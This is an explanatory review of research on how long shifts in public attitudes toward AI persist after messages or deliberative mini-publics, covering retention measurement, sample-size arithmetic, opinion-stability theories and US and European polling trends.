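# How Long Changes in Public Attitudes toward AI Last after Persuasion or Deliberation

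## What counts as a lasting change of attitude, and how is it measured?

People's attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) can change after they read an article, talk to a chatbot or spend a weekend discussing the subject with other citizens. Research on durability measures how much of that change remains weeks or months later. This matters because governments and AI companies use public input long after they collect it. A ministry may consult citizens on a law that stays in force for a decade, and a company may train a chatbot on values that a panel endorsed over one weekend. If the panel's members return to their earlier views within months, the chatbot will follow opinions they no longer hold.

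Most experiments on public opinion cannot show whether a change of attitude lasts, because participants read a text and answer questions about it within a few minutes. The political scientists Gaines, Kuklinski and Quirk objected in 2007 that such results matter for politics only if the effects last for weeks or months. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) responded to this objection by recontacting participants in 18 experiments on American political issues. Few researchers have recontacted participants in studies of attitudes toward AI, so the methods and much of the evidence on durability come from research on other subjects.

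### Attitudes, messages and mini-publics

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, such as support for a rule on AI. A factual belief is about what is true, such as whether a chatbot can give working instructions for a cyberattack. Someone may learn that it can and still oppose regulation, so if people remember the facts in a follow-up survey, that does not show that their change of attitude has lasted.

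Persuasion is an attempt to move attitudes in a direction the persuader has chosen. Framing is the choice of which side of an issue to stress. In a framing experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different presentations of an issue and then ask everyone the same questions. Coppock distinguishes framing from information by treating an attitude as a weighted sum of considerations. Suppose a person's support for AI regulation equals 0.5 times a concern for safety plus 0.2 times a concern for privacy. An article that dwells on safety may raise the first weight to 0.8, which is framing. An article about job losses provides information, adding a third term to the sum if the person had never thought of them. Real messages usually combine framing and information.

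Deliberation means weighing reasons with other people by explaining one's views in terms they could accept and listening to their replies. It is meant to produce considered judgments, which are the opinions people hold after weighing balanced information and competing arguments. A mini-public is a small group of citizens that organizers select to resemble the population and bring together to deliberate. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are both mini-publics, but they produce different kinds of results.

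A deliberative poll begins and ends with the same survey. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organizers first poll a random, representative sample, then send its members balanced briefing materials and invite them to a weekend of discussion. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts and politicians, and then answer the survey again. A citizens' assembly takes longer. Its members, chosen by lottery, learn about an issue, deliberate and agree on recommendations, usually by majority vote. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives averages from a 2020 database. The deliberative polls averaged 226 participants and lasted an average of 1.6 days. The six citizens' assemblies averaged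 90 participants and 18.8 days of meetings over 47 weeks.

In another chapter of the OECD report, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė stress that most deliberative processes produce one collective view instead of many individual ones. A written recommendation stays the same even if members later change their minds, so to find out whether they still agree with it, researchers have to survey them individually, both before and after the assembly.

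### Three surveys and a control group

The basic design surveys people before the treatment (T1), right after it (T2), and weeks or months later in a first follow-up (T3). The treatment is a message, conversation or deliberation. A control group of comparable people answers the same surveys without the treatment. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), the treatment was "America in One Room", a deliberative poll on five areas of US policy, none of them AI. The 523 participants answered T1 before they met in Dallas in September 2019, T2 just before they left the hotel, and T3 ten months later. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions in parallel.

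Researchers need the T1 survey because people's later reports of whether they changed their minds are a poor substitute for it. In *Awareness of opinion change*, Himmelroos and Christensen (2024) compared such reports with before-and-after answers in two Finnish mini-publics, one with 135 people on nuclear power and one with 207 on immigration. Just over a fifth of the participants in each agreed that their position had changed. The correlation between reporting a change and the number of questions on which a person had actually switched sides was 0.19 for nuclear power and 0.24 for immigration, where 1 would be a perfect match. Random variation in survey answers would weaken these correlations even if everyone's memory were perfect, but it would not explain why people whose views had grown more extreme were less likely than others to report any change.

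Once researchers have all three surveys, they can calculate retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains at follow-up. The immediate and follow-up effects are both differences-in-differences, meaning the change in the treated group minus the change in the control group over the same period.

Immediate effect = (treated at T2 − treated at T1) − (control at T2 − control at T1)

Follow-up effect = (treated at T3 − treated at T1) − (control at T3 − control at T1)

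Retention = follow-up effect ÷ immediate effect

An invented example shows how much the control group matters. Two groups rate their support for mandatory safety tests of AI systems on a scale from 0 to 100. One group then spends a day in discussion, and the other, the control group, does not.

| Average support | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 40 | 52 | 46 |
| Control group | 40 | 41 | 43 |

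From T1 to T2, the treated group rose by 12 points and the control group by 1, so the immediate effect is 12 − 1 = 11 points. At T3, the treated group was still 6 points above its T1 level and the control group was 3 points above its own, so the follow-up effect is 6 − 3 = 3 points. Retention is therefore 3/11, or 27%. Ignoring the control group would give 6/12, or 50%. Similarly, participants in America in One Room still held significantly different policy views at T3 than at T1, but the lasting effect appeared to vanish once Fishkin and colleagues compared participants' changes with those in the control group.

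This correction is especially important for AI because the subject is so often in the news. A new model, an accident or a proposed law can shift the whole public's answers between T2 and T3. Without a control group, alarming news would make the effect of a safety campaign seem to last longer than it did, and encouraging news would make it seem to fade sooner.

Retention can be low even when people keep their new views. If the treated group in the example had stayed at 52 through T3 while news coverage raised the control group from 40 to 52, the follow-up effect would be (52 − 40) − (52 − 40) = 0. Retention would also be zero, although the treated group had not moved back. Reversion, the movement of opinions back toward their level before the treatment, is a separate quantity, and readers can distinguish it from low retention only if researchers publish both groups' averages at every survey.

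Even with a control group, outside events can distort the comparison if they affect the two groups differently. A person who has just spent a weekend learning about AI may follow the news more closely than someone in the control group, or interpret it differently. Fishkin and colleagues faced a problem of this kind when the COVID-19 pandemic arrived between their surveys. They checked whether participants and controls with similar starting positions judged the US government's response to the pandemic differently, and found no difference.

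The way researchers form the control group also matters. When they assign people at random, the groups start out alike except for chance, so Coppock can divide the gap between them at follow-up by the gap right after treatment. People who agree to travel to a deliberative weekend may differ from those who only answer surveys. Fishkin and colleagues compared their two groups at T1 and found no significant differences on five of seven political knowledge questions, and almost none in how people regarded their political opponents. This is reassuring, but the groups could still differ in traits the study did not measure.

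### Stable averages and changing people

Retention compares a group's average effect at two times, so it can't show whether individuals kept their changes. Coppock gives an extreme example in which half of a sample responds to a message at once but loses the whole effect by the follow-up, while the other half shows no effect at first and the full effect later. Retention is 100% because the average effect is the same both times, even though nobody who changed at first kept that change.

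In a more ordinary hypothetical case about AI, 60 of 100 people who have deliberated support a licensing rule at T2 and 60 support it at T3, but in between, 15 supporters have turned against the rule and 15 opponents have come to support it. An agency can rely on the 60% to measure support for the rule, but a researcher who used it to judge whether deliberation gave people settled convictions would be badly misled, since 30 of the 100 changed sides.

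The Finnish mini-public on nuclear power shows the same pattern in real data, though only during the deliberation, not at a later follow-up. Himmelroos and Christensen found that participants' average net shift toward either pole was small, 0.19 on an index with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.30. Yet participants switched sides on an average of about two of the eight questions. Some of that switching was probably noise, because people answer the same question a little differently each time. A control group helps here too, because if its members switch sides as often as the treated group, the treatment did not add to the switching.

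No survey can measure how much of a treatment's effect each person retained, because researchers cannot observe how someone who received the treatment would have answered without it. They can still report how many people in each group changed sides, alongside the averages.

### Who answers, what they say, and which effects get a second look

Attrition is the loss of participants between surveys, and it biases results if those who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose half of a treated group scores 62 at T2 and the other half scores 42, for an average of 52. If half the less supportive members ignore the follow-up, the average among the rest rises to about 55, though nobody has changed their mind. Similar losses in the control group would offset part of this error, but losses often differ between groups. Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in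 a Panel Survey Experiment*, told American adults where Donald Trump and Barack Obama stood on five policy issues and surveyed them again three days later. Only about 9% of those who finished the first survey missed the second. Even so, of the 92 people who dropped out at any point after treatment, 63 had been in the control condition on foreign aid and 29 in the treated condition. They suspected this imbalance was due to chance, repeated the analysis without that issue, and got substantively the same results.

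Researchers often calculate both effects only among people who answered both surveys, as Coppock does, so that a change in the sample is not mistaken for a change of mind. This assumes that the treatment did not influence who came back, and the result describes only the people who did. Fishkin and colleagues compared the make-up of their groups at each survey and found that the differences in age, education, party and similar traits stayed stable. This check cannot rule out that the participants who enjoyed the weekend most were also the most willing to answer again.

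People may also say what they think the organizer wants to hear. This pressure is probably strongest at T2, when the message is still on the screen or the moderators are still in the building, and weaker months later. It inflates the immediate effect, which makes retention look too low. In the invented example, if 3 of the 11 points at T2 came from politeness, the real immediate effect was 8 points and retention was 3/8, or 38%, instead of 27%.

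Memory can make a change look more lasting than it is, because people who recall their T2 answer may repeat it at T3 to appear consistent. To test this, Tappin and Hewitt randomly assigned some participants to give no opinions in the first survey. If remembered answers had produced the lasting effect, it should have been weaker among these people. It was about 0.08 standard deviations stronger, a difference well within the range of chance. This result comes from brief political cues tested over three days, and people could remember what they said much better after a weekend of discussion.

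The choice of which effects to follow up can also bias estimates of how long they last. Because a second survey costs money, researchers tend to follow up effects that looked large the first time, and some of those looked large by chance. If a message truly moves people by 4 points and nothing fades, but chance raises the first estimate to 7, a follow-up that finds 4 will make retention appear to be 57%. Coppock's study and Tappin and Hewitt's study both used material that had produced sizable effects in earlier research, but they measured the immediate effect again in new samples, which largely avoids this error. Their results still apply only to messages that work well at once, because neither study would have included a message whose effect started small and grew.

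Retention (the follow-up effect divided by the immediate effect) is best calculated for large immediate effects, because the ratio is unstable when the immediate effect is close to zero. For example, an immediate effect of 0.5 points and a follow-up effect of 2 points give a retention of 400%, but a slightly different sample could change the immediate effect to −0.5 points and retention to −400%. For weak messages, it is better to report the two effects in points without calculating retention.

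Retention figures also depend on when they are measured. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a five-wave study of messages on climate change, found that the effects of three messages lasted much better than the effect of one after a week, but that this advantage had disappeared by the eighth week. A single follow-up at either date would have missed the change.

### Why a follow-up that finds nothing often settles little

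Researchers often classify an effect as persistent or not by whether the T3 result is statistically significant. Coppock objects to this practice, and a 2003 experiment by Druckman and Nelson, which Coppock cites, shows the problem. A frame raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later the effect was 0.41 points, but only about half of the sample had answered. The later effect did not differ significantly from either zero or 0.71, so the data fitted complete disappearance and complete persistence about equally well.

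Arithmetic explains why this happens so easily. Suppose that a message about AI raises support for a rule by 4 points on a 100-point scale and that half of the effect remains at T3. Answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Researchers usually want 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size if it exists, from a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it does not. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

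n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (effect)²

where 1.96 reflects the 5% test and 0.84 the 80% power. Detecting 4 points takes about 610 people per group. Detecting 2 points takes about 2,450, because halving an effect quadruples the sample required.

Suppose a study recruits 610 people per group, enough to detect the immediate effect, and loses none of them. If half of the original effect, 2 points, remains at T3, the study has about a 29% chance of detecting it. If its estimate were 1 point, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.8 to 3.8 points, a range that includes both a slight reversal and nearly full retention. Real intervals can be almost as wide. Tappin and Hewitt estimated retention at 0.48 after three days, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.84.

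The cheapest way to reduce the required sample is to adjust statistically for people's T1 answers. People who strongly supported a rule before the treatment mostly support it afterwards, so the adjustment removes much of the variation that obscures the effect. If the T1 answers correlate 0.8 with the T3 answers, the required sample shrinks to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of its original size, from about 2,450 per group to about 880. Subtracting each person's T1 answer instead, as in a plain difference-in-differences, requires about 980. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found in 2021 that asking a question before the treatment as well as after it greatly improves precision without biasing the estimated effects, although some researchers had worried that the first question would distort the later answers. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* followed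 up their work with six classic experiments in three samples of US adults, 13,163 people in all.

The saving depends on how stable people's answers are. With a correlation of 0.6, which is more plausible after a long gap or on a subject that people have barely thought about, the requirement rises to about 1,570 people per group. Researchers also have to allow for attrition. A team that needs 880 people per group at T3 and expects to lose 40% of its starting sample must recruit about 1,470 per group.

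Few mini-publics have nearly that many participants. With a correlation of 0.8, a control group of equal size and no dropouts, a deliberative poll with the OECD average of 226 participants has at least an 80% chance of detecting a remaining effect only if the effect is about 4 points or more. For a citizens' assembly of 90, the threshold is about 6 points. These figures are optimistic, because people who talk in the same small group influence one another and so provide less independent information than the same number of strangers would.

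## How settled are public attitudes toward AI to begin with?

People can return to an earlier view only if they had one. Someone who has never thought about licensing AI models will still answer a survey question about it, and may answer differently a month later without reading about or discussing it in between. Political scientists have two main explanations for this instability, which lead to different expectations about attitudes toward AI.

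### Made-up answers and mixed feelings

The political scientist Philip Converse studied a US survey that interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers four years apart matched about as well as their answers two years apart, whereas gradual changes of mind would have made the four-year match worse. Converse concluded in 1964 that a minority had firm opinions on the question and that everyone else answered more or less at random. Such answers, which people make up on the spot because an interviewer expects one, became known as non-attitudes. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce much of the same instability among people with real opinions.

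Suppose that 40 of 100 people have firm opinions on licensing AI models, split evenly for and against, and the other 60 answer at random in each survey. About 30 of the 100 will switch sides between any two surveys, and the correlation between the two sets of answers will be about 0.4, whether the surveys are one month or two years apart.

John Zaller offered a different account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller argued that most people hold a mixture of considerations, many of them conflicting, and answer a question by averaging the few that come to mind. Imagine 100 people who each hold six considerations in favor of licensing and four against, and who answer according to whichever comes to mind first. In each survey, about 60 will support licensing, but about 48 will change their answers between any two surveys because they are ambivalent, not because they lack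 opinions.

On a new subject such as AI, Converse's account predicts that many people will choose "not sure" when a survey offers it, and that individuals' answers will often change even over short periods. A message might influence an otherwise random answer, but there would be no underlying attitude to change. Zaller's account predicts that answers will shift in a consistent direction when the wording or the news brings certain considerations to mind. It also predicts that an average over several questions will be steadier than a single answer, because it draws on more considerations. A message would have a lasting effect if people later recalled a consideration it had given them.

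### How much the wording matters

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for government-run national-security tests of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Wording accounts for only part of this 19-point range, because the questions also described different policies.

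A cleaner comparison in the same survey kept the wording of one option, a ban on data centers in the voter's area, and changed the alternative. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose the ban. When it was data centers with safety and security rules, 38% did. Voters with firm views could produce this difference. Someone who prefers regulated data centers to a ban, and a ban to unregulated data centers, would choose the ban only in the first question.

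The lopsided results also limit how many people could have been answering at random. Only 8% chose no regulation over mandatory standards, and 14% were not sure. People choosing at random between the two policies would have split evenly, so they could have made up at most about 16% of the sample. This limit does not apply to people who had no opinion but picked whichever option sounded more responsible. People without an opinion are more likely to inflate support for agree-or-disagree statements, such as the call for a guaranteed "off switch" that 86% endorsed, because they tend to agree.

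The institute recruited its sample from online panels that anyone can join, a method that can badly distort results. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five US surveys that used random samples. More people were negative than positive about AI in every survey, but the ratio varied a great deal with the answer options. In Gallup's survey, 39% said AI does more harm than good, 9% said more good than harm, and about half chose a middle answer, so negative views outnumbered positive ones by more than four to one. Quinnipiac University's question had no middle answer, and 55% expected more harm and 34% more good, a ratio of less than two to one. The surveys took place two months apart and worded their questions differently, so the middle answer may not explain the whole difference.

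Other questions produce larger majorities. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly and a quarter said at about the right pace. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, which Roser also cites, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

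However, people can be more concerned than excited about AI and still not worry about it much. In 2025, half of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. In the same year, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Elsey and Moss, 2025), which reports on a large US survey run by the research organization Rethink Priorities, found that 56% of adults worried about AI's effects "only a little bit" or "not at all".

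Pulse also included a direct test of wording. About 1,400 people rated a statement of concern about problems such as biased algorithms and violations of privacy, and as many others rated a version that contrasted these problems with more speculative dangers. Average agreement, on a scale from −3 to +3, was 1.4 for the plain statement and 1.0 for the contrasting version. People who agreed with the contrasting version were also more likely to agree that AI poses a significant danger, even though that version plays down extreme risks. Elsey and Moss suspect that the answers reflect a broad tendency to worry about AI, which fits Zaller's account better than Converse's. This pattern also suggests that people are more settled in their general feeling about AI than in their position on any particular claim.

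Some evidence supports Converse too. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast on AI, that the share of people answering "not sure" reaches the high teens or low twenties on some AI questions. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, that share ranged from 13% to 21% across six questions that asked people to choose between policies.

Political parties give people another way to form an opinion quickly. In Zaller's account, people resist an argument when they recognize that it conflicts with their loyalties, and they usually need politicians to point out the conflict. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Donald Trump (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*). On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the highest share for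 any of the eight. But the parties already differ on some AI questions. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, though the two groups were only 5 points apart on the off switch in June. If politicians make AI a more partisan issue, people may become harder to persuade, and changes of attitude that go against their party may be less likely to last.

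### Concern rose in 2023, and has since held steady or dipped and recovered

The longest of these series is the Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. It gives the percentages of US adults who feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
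|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed within 2 points of that level since. Pew introduced the question differently in 2021, but this wouldn't explain the rise, which came between the next two surveys.

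Elsey and Moss measured a similar rise in worry between 2023 and early 2025. They report the probability that a randomly chosen person in the later survey is more worried than a randomly chosen person in the earlier one, counting ties as half, so 0.50 means no difference. The probability was 0.59 when they compared early 2025 with April 2023, 0.57 with June 2023 and 0.51 with the summer of 2024. If worry follows a bell curve, these values correspond to rises of about 0.32, 0.25 and 0.04 standard deviations. Most of the increase had therefore happened by mid-2024.

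Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows more change. The share who said that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose more sharply, from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew's annual question showed neither the fall nor the rise. If a campaign had begun in 2025 and followed people up in 2026, public opinion would have shifted even without the campaign by Gallup's measure, but not by Pew's.

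Some reported trends come from a change in who answered. Just Capital, a nonprofit that polls the public about business, reported in *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) that the share of the public expecting AI to be a net positive for society rose from 58% to 66% in a few months. But the second survey left out people who did not use or care about AI, about 28% of the original population. If 37% of those people expected a net positive, the share among the whole public would still have been 58%. Just Capital warns against treating the difference as a precise trend.

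All these surveys are repeated cross-sections, which ask a new sample each time. They can track the public's average but not how any one person's views change. Elsey and Moss go too far when they say that 57% to 59% of adults would be expected to report more worry in 2025 than they themselves would have in 2023. Their statistic compares pairs of different people, and many patterns of individual change could produce it. The same problem affects a survey that asked new people one question about AI development every day. eWeek, a technology news site, reported that more people came to see AI as valuable as they encountered new developments, but the survey never asked anyone twice.

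### What happens when researchers ask the same people again

The average answer to a survey question can stay nearly the same even when many individuals' answers change. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked 3,712 people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much risk they would take with their savings. According to *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), the average rose only from 1.72 to 1.83 on a four-point scale, but the correlation between a person's two answers was 0.47. Some of these people had probably changed their minds during the financial crisis, which came between the interviews.

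Few researchers have published comparable figures for AI, and the clearest come from students. In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) gave 150 students in Germany a 12-question scale of general attitudes toward AI twice, about 31 days apart. The two scores correlated at 0.80, and the average hardly changed. Some of the mismatch between the scores was noise within each survey, which can be estimated from how consistently a person answers the 12 questions. This consistency was 0.91 in the first survey and 0.89 in the second, so the correlation corrected for noise is 0.80 ÷ √(0.91 × 0.89), or about 0.89. *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad* reports a retest correlation of 0.86 for a scale of attitudes toward generative AI among 378 postgraduates in China.

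Random answers could not have produced figures this high. But both groups were well educated, and neither scale measured support for a particular law. Scores that combine many questions are also steadier than single answers, as Zaller's account predicts. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports lower average correlations for individual questions over two weeks, even on familiar subjects: 0.70 for race and immigration and 0.75 for gender and family. If the general public answered a single question about AI policy twice, months apart, the correlation would probably be below the students' 0.80.

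The difference affects how many people a follow-up study needs. In the earlier sample-size example, a correlation of 0.47, like that for financial risk, would raise the number needed per group from about 880 to about 1,910. Researchers can avoid some of this increase by asking several questions about each policy and averaging the answers.

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) surveyed a broader sample, Dutch adults, about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023. Views of whether it would make society better or worse became slightly more positive, with a standardized coefficient of 0.07. Expectations of how large its influence would be fell slightly, and a person's expectation in one survey predicted their expectation in the next with a coefficient of about 0.51. The model also allowed for lasting differences between people, so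 the 0.51 is not a retest correlation. It also concerns a belief about the size of ChatGPT's influence, not an evaluation of ChatGPT. About half of the 2,216 people recruited took part in the final survey.

Larger panels exist, but researchers have mostly used them to study what predicts attitudes toward AI, not how stable each person's attitude is. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. People with consistently higher political trust, particularly in the European Union, were more positive about AI. If attitudes toward AI rest partly on such long-standing outlooks, they may return to where they were after a message or discussion, even among people who know little about the subject. A Finnish panel of workers may provide more direct evidence of stability. The WorkAI project's *Fourth wave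 of the longitudinal WorkAI Survey completed* reports that 1,437 people, 68% of the original sample, responded again in early 2026 to a survey that included questions on attitudes toward AI.

Interviewing the same panel repeatedly may change its members' attitudes by prompting them to think about the subject. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) examines whether this happens. The risk seems greatest when people have not yet formed a view. A control group that answers the same surveys gets the same prompting, which is another reason to include one.

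### Do events or personal use change opinions for good?

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the event most likely to have had a lasting effect. Pew's measure of concern rose sharply the next year and has not come back down. But much else happened in 2023, including public warnings about AI from its developers, and an annual survey cannot separate these causes. Dutch attitudes did not sour in the same way that year, though the questions about ChatGPT began only after its launch, too late to capture an immediate reaction. Dubèl and colleagues also compared people who saw more and less news about ChatGPT. Among those who had not yet heard of it, their model predicted that 54% of people with high news exposure would learn of it by the next survey, against 45% of those with low exposure. News exposure had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would improve society.

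There is less evidence on more recent events. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. Gallup's survey the next month found that the share of people who believe AI does more harm than good had risen 8 points since 2025, while Pew's survey in June found concern only 2 points higher than a year earlier. Neither organization had surveyed people just before the announcement, so neither change can be attributed to it, and a reaction that faded within weeks would not have appeared in Pew's figures. Elsey and Moss expect a major AI incident to affect worry, but they have not tested this. Testing it would require frequent surveys to detect the reaction and a panel that follows the same people to see whose attitudes stayed changed.

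Using AI does not seem to make populations more comfortable with it. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and opinions worsened in the second of those years. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes a similar pattern in Gallup's international data, where people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. These comparisons cannot show how using AI affects an individual's attitude. The most fearful people in a wealthy country may be those who never use AI, and people who already like it probably adopt it sooner.

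A panel survey can provide better evidence by following the same people as their experience with AI changes. Bergdahl, Latikka and colleagues (2023) surveyed 828 Finnish adults twice and found that feelings of autonomy and of connection with others were associated with more positive and less negative attitudes toward AI over time. What people get out of the technology may therefore matter more than how often they use it. Firmer evidence would require giving randomly chosen non-users access to an AI system and surveying them and a control group months later.

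## Do messages about AI change minds?

Reading a message about AI does change how people answer questions, but the effect in experiments so far ranges from almost nothing to about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and researchers have usually measured it within minutes. In two experiments, researchers questioned the same people again later. In one, they asked American workers about algorithms in government several days after the workers had read experts' comments on AI. In the other, they recontacted German workers nine months after telling them how exposed their jobs were to automation, but asked about job searches, not attitudes toward AI.

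### A sentence, an article and five headlines

Very short messages do little to change support for AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave some Americans in a national survey a single sentence about AI, either a hopeful one about it improving lives and solving many of the world's problems or a warning that it could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw neither sentence, 59% among those who read the hopeful one and 55% among those who read the warning.

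Reading a full article changed attitudes more. In May 2024 researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from an online panel that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group then went straight to the questions, while the other two groups first read a mock news article of a little over 400 words, on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered the same subjects, including education. The article on benefits described AI tailoring lessons to each student, while the article on risks described students who no longer learned to write and spent more time with devices than with teachers. The table shows the effects relative to the control group, in points on seven-point scales.

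| Outcome | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no clear effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | no clear effect | +0.31 |

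The published figures in the second and third rows are identical, perhaps because of a copying error. The article on risks had two to three times the effect of the article on benefits. With only one article on each side, there is no way to tell whether bad news about AI is more persuasive than good news or this article was simply stronger.

The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a filter that did not apply to the control group. The people left in the two article groups were therefore more patient on average, and patient readers may hold different views of AI. This can't explain why the two article groups moved in opposite directions, so the 1.2-point gap between them on the first outcome is the safest estimate of the articles' effect. The experiment had no follow-up survey.

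Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction from AI distract the public from the harm it already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

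The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, although the second increase was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the second experiment, consistent with the critics' argument, the same headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the change was +0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

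This is good evidence that worrying more about one risk does not make readers worry less about another, though it is weaker evidence about politics. People can raise both ratings at once, but a legislature has limited time, so extinction could still displace bias from its agenda over several months. Each person took part in only one of the three experiments, so the later ones repeated the test on new people rather than following up the first group.

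### Why beliefs about jobs move more easily than policy preferences

Economists and political scientists have mostly studied messages about work. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Each of three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group read no forecast. Compared with the control group, the three groups combined were modestly more worried about losing jobs to technology, but their support for retraining, a universal basic income and other policies was essentially the same.

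The date made little difference, and not in the expected direction. Only the group that read about 2060 was significantly more worried than the control group, perhaps because people found a distant date more believable. Menon and Zhang call the public's expectations about automation "remarkably stable", but they surveyed each person once and acknowledge that their design cannot track change over time. They showed that one short text did little to change expectations, but the same people might have answered quite differently by the end of the year.

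Beliefs changed more easily in an experiment in the United States and Japan. Researchers asked people what share of jobs generative AI would replace, told them that an expert analysis put it at either 14% or 47%, and then asked again. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, people in both countries moved their estimates toward the experts' figure, and were more likely to do so when the forecast was for further in the future. Some may have just given the answer they thought was expected, which is fairly obvious when a survey asks for a number, supplies one and asks again. People also probably had no firm view on the exact percentage.

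Information can also calm people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found that most people surveyed in the US and Germany saw digital technologies and automation as a major threat to employment, and a quarter worried about their own prospects. Reading scientific findings on the likely effects reduced these concerns, though people's responses depended on what they already believed.

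When researchers measure beliefs and policy preferences in the same experiment, the preferences often change less than the beliefs. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reviews two earlier studies. Zhang (2022) found that information about automation changed people's factual beliefs about its risks but not the policies they supported. Gallego and colleagues (2022) found that such information increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers.

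Treating an attitude as a weighted sum of considerations helps explain this lag. Suppose a person's belief about whether AI will do good has a weight of 0.25 in their view of regulation. A message that moves the belief by 0.8 points will then move their view of regulation by only 0.2. The 2024 article on risks had similar effects, moving beliefs about AI's impact by 0.80 points and the perceived importance of federal regulation by 0.21. The rest of a person's view of regulation may come from their party, trust in government or ideas about business, none of which the article mentioned. Regulation was also popular to begin with, which left less room for support to grow.

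Support for developing AI fell by 0.67 points in the same experiment, so messages can change some policy-like attitudes. The effect seems to depend on how directly the message bears on the question. Whether to develop AI is almost the same question as whether AI will do good. But to support a basic income because of AI, a person has to expect job losses, want the government to respond and prefer that response to others. An experiment on AI's environmental impact fits this explanation. Messages praising the impact lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidizing the adoption of AI-enabled technology, while critical messages did the reverse.

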